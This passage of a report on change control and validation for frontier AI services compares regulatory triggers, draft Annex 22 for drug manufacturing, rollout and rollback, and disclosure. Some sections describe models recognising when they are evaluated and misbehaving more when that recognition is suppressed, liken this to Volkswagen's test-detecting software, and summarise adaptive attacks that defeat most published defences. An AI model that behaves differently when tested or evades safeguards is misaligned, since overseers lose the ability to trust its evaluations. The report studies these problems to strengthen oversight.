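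Meta's framework based its thresholds on how much a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as the spread of a biological weapon. A prompt edit would matter only if it added to that danger. xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical targets, including an answer rate below 1 in 20 on a set of restricted questions. Loosening a filter could push Grok over that limit, but without a testing schedule, xAI might not find out. The framework also described its measures as ones xAI "may utilize".

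A company could adopt a broader trigger for reassessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for a full assessment whenever there are material changes to a model's capabilities, tendencies or "configurations". It also calls for a lighter evaluation before the developer gives a model new tools. The developer would still decide which changes are material, but it would at least have to consider whether a new prompt or threshold counts.

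These frameworks, the state laws and the Code of Practice all deal mainly with severe harm. California's law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The flattering version of GPT-4o, the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt and the faults in Claude Code would probably not have triggered a new assessment under any of them.

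### Would a configuration change trigger a duty?

The table gives the likely answers. For the companies, it refers to the versions of their frameworks that were current in December 2025.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Edited prompt or new default | Loosened classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | New assessment if the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | New assessment on the same conditions |
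| EU ban on abusive sexual images | In force | Possible breach if the edit removes a necessary safeguard | Possible breach if the remaining safeguards are inadequate |
| EU one-third test for companies adapting a model | In force, indicative only | Almost never | Not by computing power, but possibly by effect on systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Updated report if the change undermines the case that risks are acceptable | Updated report on the same condition, which is easier to meet |
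| California SB 53 | In force | Report only if the company's own criteria require it | Possible breach if the company's framework promises the safeguard |
| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| OpenAI | Company policy | Only with a significant change, such as a major new feature | Probably, if the old safeguards report no longer applies |
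| Google DeepMind | Company policy | Only if capability or performance rises materially | Internal review if the safety case changes materially |
| Anthropic | Replaced in February 2026 | Only if capability rises notably | No new assessment, but required safeguards must stay in place |
| Meta | Company policy | Only if it makes a catastrophe more likely | Only if it makes a catastrophe more likely |
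| xAI | Company policy | No set time for testing | No set time for testing, but possible breach of a numerical target |

### Too few reports or too many?

Abraham and Bucknall argue that regulators attach most duties to the model's weights, while companies often change behaviour through prompts, classifiers and routing. This is a fair criticism of the one-third test and of California's "substantially modified" models. It applies less to the Code of Practice, which covers new tools and changes in use, but a company can still decide under the Code that an edit is not material and tell nobody.

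One proposal would replace the word "material" with three kinds of trigger. A large shift in capability or in refusals on a fixed set of tests would require a full new evaluation. A smaller but measurable drift in behaviour would require the company to update its documentation. Any change to a component, such as a system prompt, classifier, router or default amount of reasoning, would require a log entry within a set time, whatever its effect. The proposal offers its numerical thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledges that companies might tune their systems to the chosen tests while behaviour drifted elsewhere. Secret or rotating tests would reduce this problem but not remove it.

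Developers object to the amount of reporting. A submission on a draft of the Code of Practice in the German parliament's lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, argued that six-monthly reports would divert safety engineers into producing "redundant documentation", and that companies should update a report only after a major shift in a model's risks. CERRE, whose series of papers had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, also wants routine changes left out of the EU's rules on substantial modification, because it fears that companies would otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment.

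Experience has led some regulators to favor requiring advance approval for fewer changes. FedRAMP now mostly accepts notices instead of approving changes in advance. The European Banking Authority has proposed a shorter list of changes that need approval, though it still wants supervisors to examine the fundamental ones.

CERRE suggests that a regulator could require periodic checks of whether a series of minor updates together amounted to a substantial modification. Drug makers already review their systems in this way. The checks would work only if the company had kept a record of the minor updates, so even this lighter approach needs something like the log that Abraham and Bucknall propose.

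The objection about volume applies much more strongly to new assessments than to log entries. A full assessment can take weeks, but software can record a prompt edit automatically. Regulators could not read thousands of entries, and an important one might well go unnoticed at first, but the log would still be useful once something had gone wrong. For example, customers affected by Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025 could have checked a public log for recent changes.

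## Where does the idea of a validated state fail for adaptive models?

A chatbot's test results can go out of date if it learns from its users or if people begin asking it different questions, even when the provider logs every edit and retests the chatbot each time. A validated state depends on six assumptions about a system and its surroundings. These assumptions hold well for the laboratory software that checks whether a tablet contains between 95.0% and 105.0% of its labelled dose. European regulators have also built them into Annex 22, a draft rule for AI in drug factories.

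| Assumption | In the tablet laboratory | In draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | The limit stays at 95.0% until someone changes it | Only static models, which do not learn in use |
| Repeatable output | A result of 94.9% fails every time | Only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs |
| Bounded range of inputs | The software receives one percentage | A description of all common and rare inputs |
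| Stable environment | A percentage means the same next year | Regular checks for falling performance and drifting inputs |
| Tests that represent use | A test entry of 94.9% works like a real one | Test data that covers every subgroup of real cases |
| Separate changes | Staff can test one change before making the next | A decision after each change on whether to retest |

### What draft Annex 22 allows

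*Annex 22*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers *critical* uses of AI, which have a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these uses must be static and deterministic. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A factory may use them for non-critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking the output.

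A camera system that looks for cracks in glass vials could qualify. The factory would list the kinds of vials and cracks the model will inspect, and set pass marks at least as high as the performance of the inspectors the model replaces. It would test the model on vials that the developers had never used. If the factory later bought vials made of different glass, someone would have to decide whether to retest the model, and justify any decision not to. When the model's confidence in a result is very low, the factory should consider having it output "undecided".

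The drafters define a dynamic model as one that adapts during use and a probabilistic model as one that might answer identical inputs differently. They rule out both but explain little about why. Presumably, they reasoned that a test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test. If the model has since adapted, the result may no longer apply to it. If its output varies, it might judge a vial correctly once and differently the next time.

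This is a better argument against learning in service than against language models. Engineers can make an openly available language model give identical answers by always choosing the most probable word and fixing the order of the calculations. That model would be static and deterministic, but the draft excludes language models by name. Determinism also doesn't guarantee the same verdict each time a vial is inspected. The camera system gives the same verdict on the same image, but a vial never produces exactly the same image twice, and a small reflection might change the verdict. The factory therefore has to measure error rates over many varied images, and it could do the same for a probabilistic model.

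### Objections, the workshop and the present status

The consultation drew about 1,300 comments and ended in October 2025, according to EMA (2026). In one of the detailed responses, ISPE (2025), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for the annex to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical uses whenever a company could justify them with a risk assessment. It objected that the draft has only two categories although risk is a matter of degree, and it cited international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. ISPE also noted that the draft never defines "direct impact", although the ban depends on that term. For example, a tool that summarises investigations does not release a batch, but the person who does may rely on its summary.

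ISPE suggested other ways to measure generative models. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a model gave and what happened. If a model is 90% sure that a batch is sound, it scores 0.01 when the batch is sound and 0.81 when it isn't, so a low average shows that its confidence is informative. ISPE also lists relevance and coherence, which offer much weaker protection because a relevant, coherent summary can still give the wrong temperature.

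IFPMA, a trade association of drug makers, made a similar complaint in *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), calling the draft's wording very prescriptive and restrictive. It suggests that regulators could agree in advance on performance criteria for models that update themselves, much as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. It acknowledges that most current manufacturing applications use locked algorithms, so the ban on learning models probably has little effect on drug makers today.

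Klimas asks in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP)* whether regulators are holding AI to the same standard as people. The question is reasonable because human inspectors also give different verdicts on the same vial. The draft already accepts some human variability. When a person decides with help from a lightly tested model, the factory must monitor that person's consistency as in any other manual process. But a fault in a shared model can simultaneously affect every factory that uses it, while a tired inspector affects one shift. A supplier can also change a model overnight without the factory noticing, which it could not do with the factory's inspectors.

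EMA arranged a workshop on these questions for 30 June and 1 July 2026, with public presentations on the first day and a private review by the drafters on the second. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how to validate an adaptive model and how guardrails, the checks around a model, can stay effective when the model changes. EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. EMA had invited academics, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leading all six topics. The drafters therefore needed to look elsewhere for a strong case against loosening the rule.

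The drafters may loosen the rule anyway. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, said in O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that they would consider basing it on a model's impact on quality and patients instead of on whether the model is deterministic. In February, EMA expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, so its ban on language models is not yet binding.

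### Answers that vary

A single test run can hide how much a model's answers vary. Suppose engineers ask two models each question in a set once, and both models get 97% right. The scores are identical, but the first model has an independent 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, so it gets a question right five times in a row only 86% of the time (0.97⁵). The second model always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the other 3%.

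When a system's output varies from run to run, a company can validate a range of outputs by specifying what every acceptable answer must have in common and measuring how often answers meet that standard. Suppose a tool sorts reports of factory problems into low, medium and high risk. The company might require it to rate serious problems as high risk in at least 99% of runs, however it words the explanation. The company should test it on many different reports, because running one report 1,000 times shows only how the tool handles that report.

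The company can also reduce random errors in service by running the tool three times and sending any disagreement to a person. If a yes-or-no decision is wrong in 3% of runs and the errors are independent, all three runs would be wrong in about one in 37,000 cases, and a person would have to review about 9% of cases. Repeating the run does not catch a mistake that the tool makes every time.

Agents are harder to validate because they can reach the same result by different routes. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for banks, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out that a validation pass covers only the routes the agent took during that pass. They would require at least 500 sample runs for the riskiest agents. A route the agent takes once in 200 runs has a 92% chance of appearing in 500 runs, but one it takes once in 10,000 runs has only a 5% chance. If an agent can place trades, the bank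 therefore also needs a fixed limit on trade size that applies to every route.

### Memory, simultaneous experiments and continual learning

A chatbot with memory stores facts about a user and adds them to later conversations, so each user has a slightly different configuration. Twenty yes-or-no facts can produce more than a million combinations. To deal with this, the company could treat memory as a test input, creating several hundred artificial users with short, long and partly false histories and running its regression suite with each. Running the same questions with memory switched off would show what the memories change. OpenAI listed memory among the changes that may have combined to make GPT-4o flatter its users, so a test that always starts with an empty memory could miss such a fault.

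Answers to the same artificial user are not independent, because a false memory that spoils the first may also spoil the next 50. The company should therefore add more artificial users, not just more messages per user.

A/B tests multiply configurations too. Ten experiments with two versions each create 1,024 combinations. On a service with a million users, each combination would reach only about 1,000 people. Engineers cannot test every combination thoroughly, but six well-chosen combinations cover every pair of settings. These six tests could still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. The company can reduce that risk by running fewer experiments at once, and it can record each user's combination so that engineers can reproduce a complaint. Anthropic had trouble reproducing Claude Code's caching bug partly because two unrelated experiments obscured it.

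Continual learning breaks the assumption of a fixed configuration because the model's weights change while people use it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned partly from its conversations, launched on Twitter in March 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Even thorough tests of the released version could not have certified how Tay would behave after those conversations.

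One alternative is to validate the update process instead of each product. Regulators do something like this for seasonal flu vaccines. Makers change the virus strains as the virus evolves, and regulators generally accept the new version without another large efficacy trial because they have already approved the manufacturing method. But a change of strain alters one well-understood ingredient, whereas further training can alter any part of a model's behaviour, so an AI company would still need to test each new version. It could let a copy of the model learn in the background, save a version every week and release that version only if it passed its tests. The public would then get a series of fixed models, each of which could have a validated state.

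### Open-ended questions, suppliers and attackers

The assumption of bounded inputs fails outright for a general chatbot because nobody can list everything people might type into it. A company can restore the assumption by narrowing the chatbot's intended use and rejecting requests outside that use.

A consultant writing for Pharmaceutical Online describes what can happen without such a boundary. His client, a European drug company, had an AI tool that rated problems in its factories by risk. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but a packaging site also used it. When the model did not find familiar words such as "sterile", it rated the problem as low or medium risk. Quality staff approved every rating because each looked plausible. Reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings and saw that none from the packaging site was high-risk.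 The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. Staff missed the error when they reviewed ratings one at a time, which shows a serious weakness in human review, the draft annex's main safeguard for generative AI.

An AI system can also change while the company using it keeps its own prompt fixed. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that banks' model rules depend on a model keeping a stable identity between reviews, but a supplier can update a language model without triggering the bank's change control. They propose an automatic inventory that records each agent's model version and a hash of its prompt, and regularly checks with the supplier which version is running. If an agent fails validation, the system blocks it and every agent that depends on it. In a simulation with 17 agents, when one agent failed, the system also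 blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running.

The simulation shows that the blocking rule works as designed, but the inventory records a new model version only if the supplier reports it. A bank can partly address this gap by requiring notice in its contract and regularly running its own tests. If the supplier refuses to give notice, the bank has to accept that it will discover changes late.

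A safety classifier can also become unfit for its purpose without any change to its weights, threshold or policy text, because attackers study it and change their methods until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, adapting their methods to each. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

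Drug factories have had little reason to plan for inputs that adapt to the inspection system, because cracked vials do not change to evade a camera. Attackers do adapt to safety classifiers, so the assumption of a stable environment fails there. A provider can give each validation an expiry date and pay testers to devise new attacks before that date. It also needs to be able to update the classifier quickly, because keeping it in its tested state after attackers have found a bypass would keep the validation records current but leave users exposed.

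### Tests that differ from real use

The same system can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Zhao uses the term *operational profile* for how often each kind of request occurs in real use. The overall chance of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × F(x)

P(x) is the share of requests of kind x, and F(x) is the chance that the system fails on one of them. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of questions about medication and 0.1% of all others. In a school where 2% of questions concern medication, it fails on about 0.2% of requests. In a hospital where 80% do, it fails on about 4%. A company can correct for unrepresentative tests by measuring the real mix of questions, weighting its test results to match, and recalculating when the mix changes.

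Regression suites seldom match the real mix of use because engineers fill them with difficult cases and past failures. Such a suite is good for finding faults but is a poor guide to how often users will meet them. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that appears every five years.

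Even a perfect sample of real questions may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing), while the human baseline was 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, but when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

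Comparing two versions on the same suite doesn't cancel out this problem if one version recognises tests more often. Suppose both versions misbehave in 10% of the tempting situations they don't recognise as tests, and never in those they do. The old version recognises 20% of the tests and therefore misbehaves in 8% of them. The new one recognises 60% and misbehaves in 4%. Engineers would conclude that the update had halved misbehaviour, although users would see no improvement. A frozen suite may also become easier to recognise over time, especially if its questions leak into training data.

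Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel engines used software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. The EU has since added emissions tests on public roads. AI companies can likewise replay real conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and check a sample of the model's behaviour in service. They can also measure how often each version appears to recognise a test. These methods only partly repair the assumption, because a replayed conversation may still contain clues that it is a test, and some dangerous situations are too rare or too harmful to wait for in real use.

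### A system that revises itself behind a gate

Some systems now propose changes to their own configuration, which could produce edits faster than people can review them. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests one way of controlling such changes. The paper's system estimates from a conversation whether the user is under 18. It combines Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights stay fixed, with instructions, rules and supporting resources.

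In each round, a second language model, DeepSeek-V3, receives the system's current errors, examples the system must continue to get right, and the results of recent edits, then proposes a revision. An automatic gate runs the revised system on 833 validation conversations. It accepts the revision only if at least one main measure improves and the revision causes no new failure that the designers have classed as unacceptable. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, must also not fall, and the system must not get worse at running successfully, following required steps or producing output in a valid format. DeepSeek-V3 cannot edit the evaluation code, so it cannot get a revision accepted by making the test easier.

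Over three runs, the gate accepted 11 of 25 candidate changes. After choosing the final versions, the researchers tested them on 1,665 new conversations, where the average F1 score was 0.920, compared with 0.897 for the initial version. The new conversations lacked the explicit clues about age that the validation conversations had contained, so the improvement carried over to a harder task.

The gate makes the assumption of separate changes hold again, because each revision waits for a decision and the old version stays in place if the revision fails. A revision could still pass by luck, since the gate requires no statistical margin and uses the same 833 conversations every round. The successful final test reduces this concern for these runs, but a system that kept revising itself for years would need fresh test data. The conversations were also artificial, and the researchers froze the system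 before the final test. The experiment therefore supports gated revision during development but does not show that a system can safely keep revising itself in service.

### Monitor continuously or approve each update?

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether approval of a medical AI system should cover only the submitted version or also later versions that learn from new data. They argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning for future changes to the algorithm.

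Their best argument is that a locked algorithm's performance can still change. A hospital may begin to treat older patients, or the relationship between a symptom and a disease may change. A regulator that examines only updates would miss the resulting decline. The packaging site's risk ratings went wrong in much the same way, when the use of the tool changed without any change to its weights.

The main objection is that monitoring finds harm only after it has happened. Suppose a company updates a cancer-screening tool every month, and missed cancers are usually discovered a year later. By the time monitoring reveals that one version misses too many cancers, the company has released about 12 more, and some patients have lost a year of treatment. Monitoring also works poorly when nobody reports the failures, as with harmful requests that a safety classifier lets through.

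Continuous monitoring works best where failures are frequent, quick to appear and easy to reverse. A company could rely on it heavily for a tool that suggests report headings, but a tool that calculates drug doses also needs testing before each update, because its first error could kill a patient. Draft Annex 22 requires both testing and monitoring even for static models, and the FDA's predetermined change control plans also combine testing before an update with monitoring after it.

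## What would change control for a frontier AI service look like?

A frontier AI service could build a complete change-control procedure from existing parts. AI companies use some of them, and researchers have proposed others. The rest come from drug makers, banks and other industries, and their value for a chatbot is an inference.

| Part | Who uses it now | What is still a proposal or an inference |
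|---|---|---|
| Recorded, hashed baseline | Replicate, for hosted models | Narayanan and Nagaraj propose hashing prompts; adding thresholds, routing and sampling settings is an inference |
| Named owners and two approvers | Drug makers | Requiring both for every prompt and threshold is an inference |
| Change classes | Nuclear plants, banks, government cloud services | Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for AI; a full set of classes is an inference |
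| Ranges approved in advance | Makers of medical devices | An inference for chatbots |
| Tests matched to the class | Anthropic has promised broad tests for every Claude Code prompt edit | Zhou proposes shorter tests for small edits |
| Staged rollout and tested rollback | AI providers often release changes in stages | Rehearsing the rollback is an inference from drug makers' practice |
| Emergency path with later review | Drug makers, government cloud services | An inference for chatbots |
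| Log open to auditors | Drug makers | Narayanan and Nagaraj propose one for banks' AI agents |
| Notice to users | OpenAI and Anthropic, for some changes | Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure of every component change |

### A baseline that software can check

The procedure starts with a single file that records the whole configuration, including the model snapshot, system prompt, thresholds and routing rules. The company's content policy belongs in the file too. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine model providers they surveyed tied its policy to a particular snapshot, so an outsider cannot tell which version of the policy applied when someone tested a model.

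The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general security controls to AI. In a draft outline, NIST (2026) advises organisations to include a model's configuration in the baseline and to analyse the impact of changes, because minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The outline also proposes controls on how organisations approve changes, who can make them and where to test them. However, it deals with security and covers only predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. NIST plans to publish guides for generative AI, agents and developers later, and hopes to finish the series in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed no newer draft when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026.

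Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter control for banks. A registry stores a hash of every approved prompt, and software compares it with the hash of the prompt in use. This check runs on every request for the riskiest agents, and daily or weekly for the others. If the hashes differ, the software raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

This check could have stopped Grok's retired instructions in July 2025 if it had covered the text that reached the model. A hash of the stored prompt file would have missed them, because other code added them later. The hash would also have to exclude dates, memories and search results, which differ between requests. Suspension may suit a bank's trading agent, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users should return automatically to its last approved configuration.

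### Who should approve a change?

Every part of the baseline needs a named owner, who answers for it when something goes wrong. The release software blocks each change until the owner and a second person from outside the team requesting it have both approved it. Overriding the block should also take two people. NIST's outline recommends giving AI agents only the access they need and giving some automated services separate identities. It would be sensible to also bar an AI agent from being the second approver of a change proposed by another copy of the same model, because both copies may overlook the same fault.

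Many companies go further and send software changes to a *change advisory board*, a committee that approves or rejects them. The evidence for these boards is poor. *Streamlining change approval*, by DORA, a research programme that surveys software teams, cites a 2019 DORA report that found no evidence that formal review by people outside the team was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval tends to make teams release changes in large batches, which fail more often. DORA recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests and monitoring.

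According to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. This is weaker evidence against external approval than it appears, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed. A week's wait for approval therefore lowers a team's score even if the review prevents failures. Some companies may also have set up approval boards because their changes kept failing.

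Besides asking firms about their changes, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, as HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that these led to over 13,767 incidents, or roughly one for every hundred changes. Changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers, but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity.

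The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. The FCA suggested that they might be acting as "flight control", coordinating changes rather than checking them. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, reports that the regulator saw a tendency towards "rubber-stamping", although most firms were confident that they could assess the risks. The high approval rate gives little reason to think that adding a board would have stopped the faulty changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already passed internal reviews. It does not prove that boards are useless, however, since teams may fix or drop weak proposals before a meeting.

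Other findings support good change procedures, though not necessarily review boards. In the FCA's sample, firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management correlated strongly with system availability, but sending every change to a board did not. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) explains that the FCA's report also favoured smaller, more frequent releases and automatic approval of small changes.

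All these results are correlations, and they mostly concern failures that people notice, such as a banking app that stops working. Monitoring can replace committee approval when a fault appears within minutes, but it is a poor substitute when a safety classifier starts to miss dangerous requests, because the service keeps running normally. A provider should therefore let colleagues review ordinary prompt edits and reserve independent approval for changes that weaken safeguards or involve deliberate trade-offs. DORA still recommends that boards have a say in decisions that trade speed against business risk.

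Even a well-chosen reviewer may approve a change without examining it. A provider could test for this by occasionally submitting a change with a planted fault, such as a line that contradicts the content policy, and recording whether the reviewer finds it. The release software would have to stop the planted change from reaching users.

### Classes and triggers

Each of the three triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose in place of the word "material" starts a different duty.

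| Trigger | What activates it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set limit on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation under the EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk, and possibly a review of who counts as the provider |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts, such as fewer replies in the required format | Updated documentation |
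| Component | A change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | A disclosed log entry within a fixed time |

They describe the numerical thresholds for these triggers as "illustrative" and do not try to settle which behaviours matter or how much drift is too much. Their list of components also omits sampling settings and leaves unclear whether moving a threshold counts as changing a classifier. A provider that adopted the list should add sampling settings and thresholds to it.

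The capability and drift triggers depend on test results, so they cannot determine which tests a company should run. The company first has to assign the change a provisional class based on what the change could affect. If the tests then reveal a larger effect, the company moves the change to a stricter class. Four classes would probably be enough.

| Class | Typical changes | Approval | Tests before release |
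|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approved | A threshold moved within an agreed range; an updated date in a prompt | Automatic if the tests pass | A short fixed suite |
| Standard | New wording in a system prompt; a different temperature | Owner and one reviewer | The full suite on every affected model |
| Major | A weaker safeguard; a default that makes answers worse but faster; a tool that can spend money | Owner and an independent reviewer with power to refuse | The full suite, expert attacks where relevant, and an updated safety argument |
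| Emergency | A stricter safeguard after an attack; switching off a faulty feature | Two people on call | A few checks, with full tests afterwards |

Some changes could be approved in advance, as under the FDA's predetermined change control plans. For example, engineers could adjust the threshold of an insult classifier within an agreed range without seeking approval each time. Any loosening of a biological-weapons classifier should need its own approval, because even one extra miss could be very serious.

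To keep teams from classifying changes too leniently, the company can adopt the European banks' rule that doubtful cases go into the strictest category. Someone other than the proposer should also check a sample of the classifications every month.

### Tests and the safety case

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends building the regression suite from past incidents and stress-test failures. The company would run it before any update to a model, prompt, memory or tool policy. The survey notes that stricter checks can delay useful improvements and suggests matching them to the risk, with tougher rules for an agent that controls high-impact tools than for an assistant that can only read.

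If engineers see the same tests every week, they will gradually tune the system to them. A separate team should therefore hold a second, hidden set of tests, tell the engineers only whether a change passed, and regularly replace some of the questions. The team can also compare scores on the two sets. If the score on the visible tests rises from 80% to 90% over a year while the hidden score stays at 80%, the engineers have probably improved the system mainly on the questions they can see. Abraham and Bucknall suggest giving qualified outsiders access to secret tests too.

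The cost of testing also falls hardest on small firms. If running a coding task costs a dollar, comparing two versions on 6,200 tasks, as a strict test of an ordinary edit might require, costs $12,400. A leading AI company could easily afford that every week, but a start-up with three employees could not. A start-up whose assistant only summarises documents could keep its prompt and settings under version control, have a colleague read each edit and run a few hundred test cases. So few cases could reveal only large declines, so the firm should rely on them only where small declines do little harm. Being small would not justify less testing if the firm wanted to give medical advice.

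For a major change, the company should also update its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update these arguments after deployment. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a template for doing so. Its main claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", and the developer supports the claim with four kinds of evidence:

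- The update went through a formal change-control procedure.
- Safety tests show no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another system.
- Safety measurements in service stay within limits set in advance.
- Records show that someone approved the revised safety case.

A non-inferiority margin would strengthen the requirement on safety tests. Lee and colleagues use one in another template, for comparing an AI system with people or an older system. Their case study, a government tool for assessing bids, illustrates that template, so it does not show how well the template for updates works.

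*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could keep such an argument current. Paid testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them. A mathematical model then estimates how many inexperienced attackers would persist that long and what harm they might cause. The developer repeats the tests after release and must respond before the estimated risk passes a fixed limit.

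The developer must also allow for the time it needs to respond. Clymer and colleagues use one month, which they call an arbitrary stand-in. The developer must show that the risk would stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. It must also show that the safeguards it tested were no stronger than those in service. Loosening a classifier invalidates that part of the argument, so the developer must retest before releasing the change. The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how attackers behave, which relies partly on experts' judgement.

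### Rollout, rollback and emergencies

After a change passes its tests, the company releases it in steps, perhaps to 1%, 10% and then all of its users. The company writes down in advance which results will stop the rollout. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose two levels of response when an agent's reasoning drifts. A person reviews any drift above a set limit, and the agent goes offline if the drift exceeds one and a half times that limit or the review takes too long. A chatbot rollout could work the same way, pausing if results decline slightly and reversing if they decline more.

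A rollback should restore the whole previous configuration, because a prompt written for a new model may not suit the old one. Engineers need to rehearse rollbacks and record how long they take. OpenAI took around 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, which is tolerable when the fault is excessive flattery but too long when the model is giving dangerous medical advice.

Approval can also delay a fix while people are being harmed. DORA advises making the normal procedure fast enough for emergencies. That is realistic for a prompt edit with automated tests, but not for a major change that experts must spend days trying to break. In an emergency, two people on call should be able to tighten a safeguard or switch off a feature after a few quick checks. The full review would follow within, say, two working days, and the change would expire after a week unless the reviewers renewed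 it.

Some urgent changes are predictable enough to approve in advance. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that adds newly discovered attacks to its training data and updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours. No committee could properly review an update every day. The developer could approve the process once, provided each update leaves the policy text unchanged, still catches the old attacks and keeps false alarms below a fixed level.

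A stricter safeguard can also do harm. If a chemistry filter blocks a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach, the delay could do more harm than the attack the filter was meant to stop. The quick checks should therefore include a few urgent, harmless questions. The company should count how often teams use the emergency path, because frequent use suggests the normal procedure is too slow or people are avoiding it.

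### What should the company disclose?

The internal log should list every change with its old and new values, reason, class, test results and approvers. Narayanan and Nagaraj want banks to record AI agents' actions in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed and that risk staff can read without going through the business team. They suggest keeping the log for as long as the bank keeps its other model records, typically seven years. An AI provider could give outside auditors the same direct access to its change log.

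Users need much less detail, and a short message in the product is enough for a change they would notice. Developers need a changelog entry their software can read. Only two of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey published a machine-readable changelog, and only two labelled the changes that were relevant to safety.

Providers have some good reasons for secrecy. Neumann and colleagues list preventing attacks, protecting proprietary methods and keeping users from learning to get round safeguards. Their survey of 109 people found overwhelming support for more openness about system prompts, but it cannot show how much attackers would gain from that openness.

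The objection applies to some details more than others. An attacker who knows a classifier's exact threshold, or which harmful requests it misses, can plan around it. The date and a general description of a change are much less useful to an attacker, but a hospital can use them to decide when to rerun its tests. The company can publish the date and description immediately, give the sensitive details to auditors, and publish a hash of the full record. When it is fixing a weakness, it can withhold the description until the fix is in place.

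### Four changes in practice

The table applies the procedure to three changes modelled on Anthropic's experience and to an emergency one. The numerical limits are examples.

| Change | Class | Approvers | Tests | Disclosure | Rollback condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt line limiting answer length | Standard | Prompt owner and an engineer from another team | Coding tasks with and without the line, on every model that receives it | Exact wording in the changelog that day | Completed tasks fall by more than 1 point on any model |
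| A lower default reasoning effort | Major | Product head and an independent reviewer | Coding, refusals and waiting times at both settings, then a trial with users | Message in the product before the change | Users abandon or repeat at least 2 points more tasks |
| A loosened biology classifier | Major | Classifier owner and a safety reviewer with no sales targets | Hidden harmful requests, fresh expert attacks and harmless questions | Newly allowed topics, error rates and number of tests; sensitive details to auditors | A bypass that works on many harmful requests, or more misses than the safety case allows |
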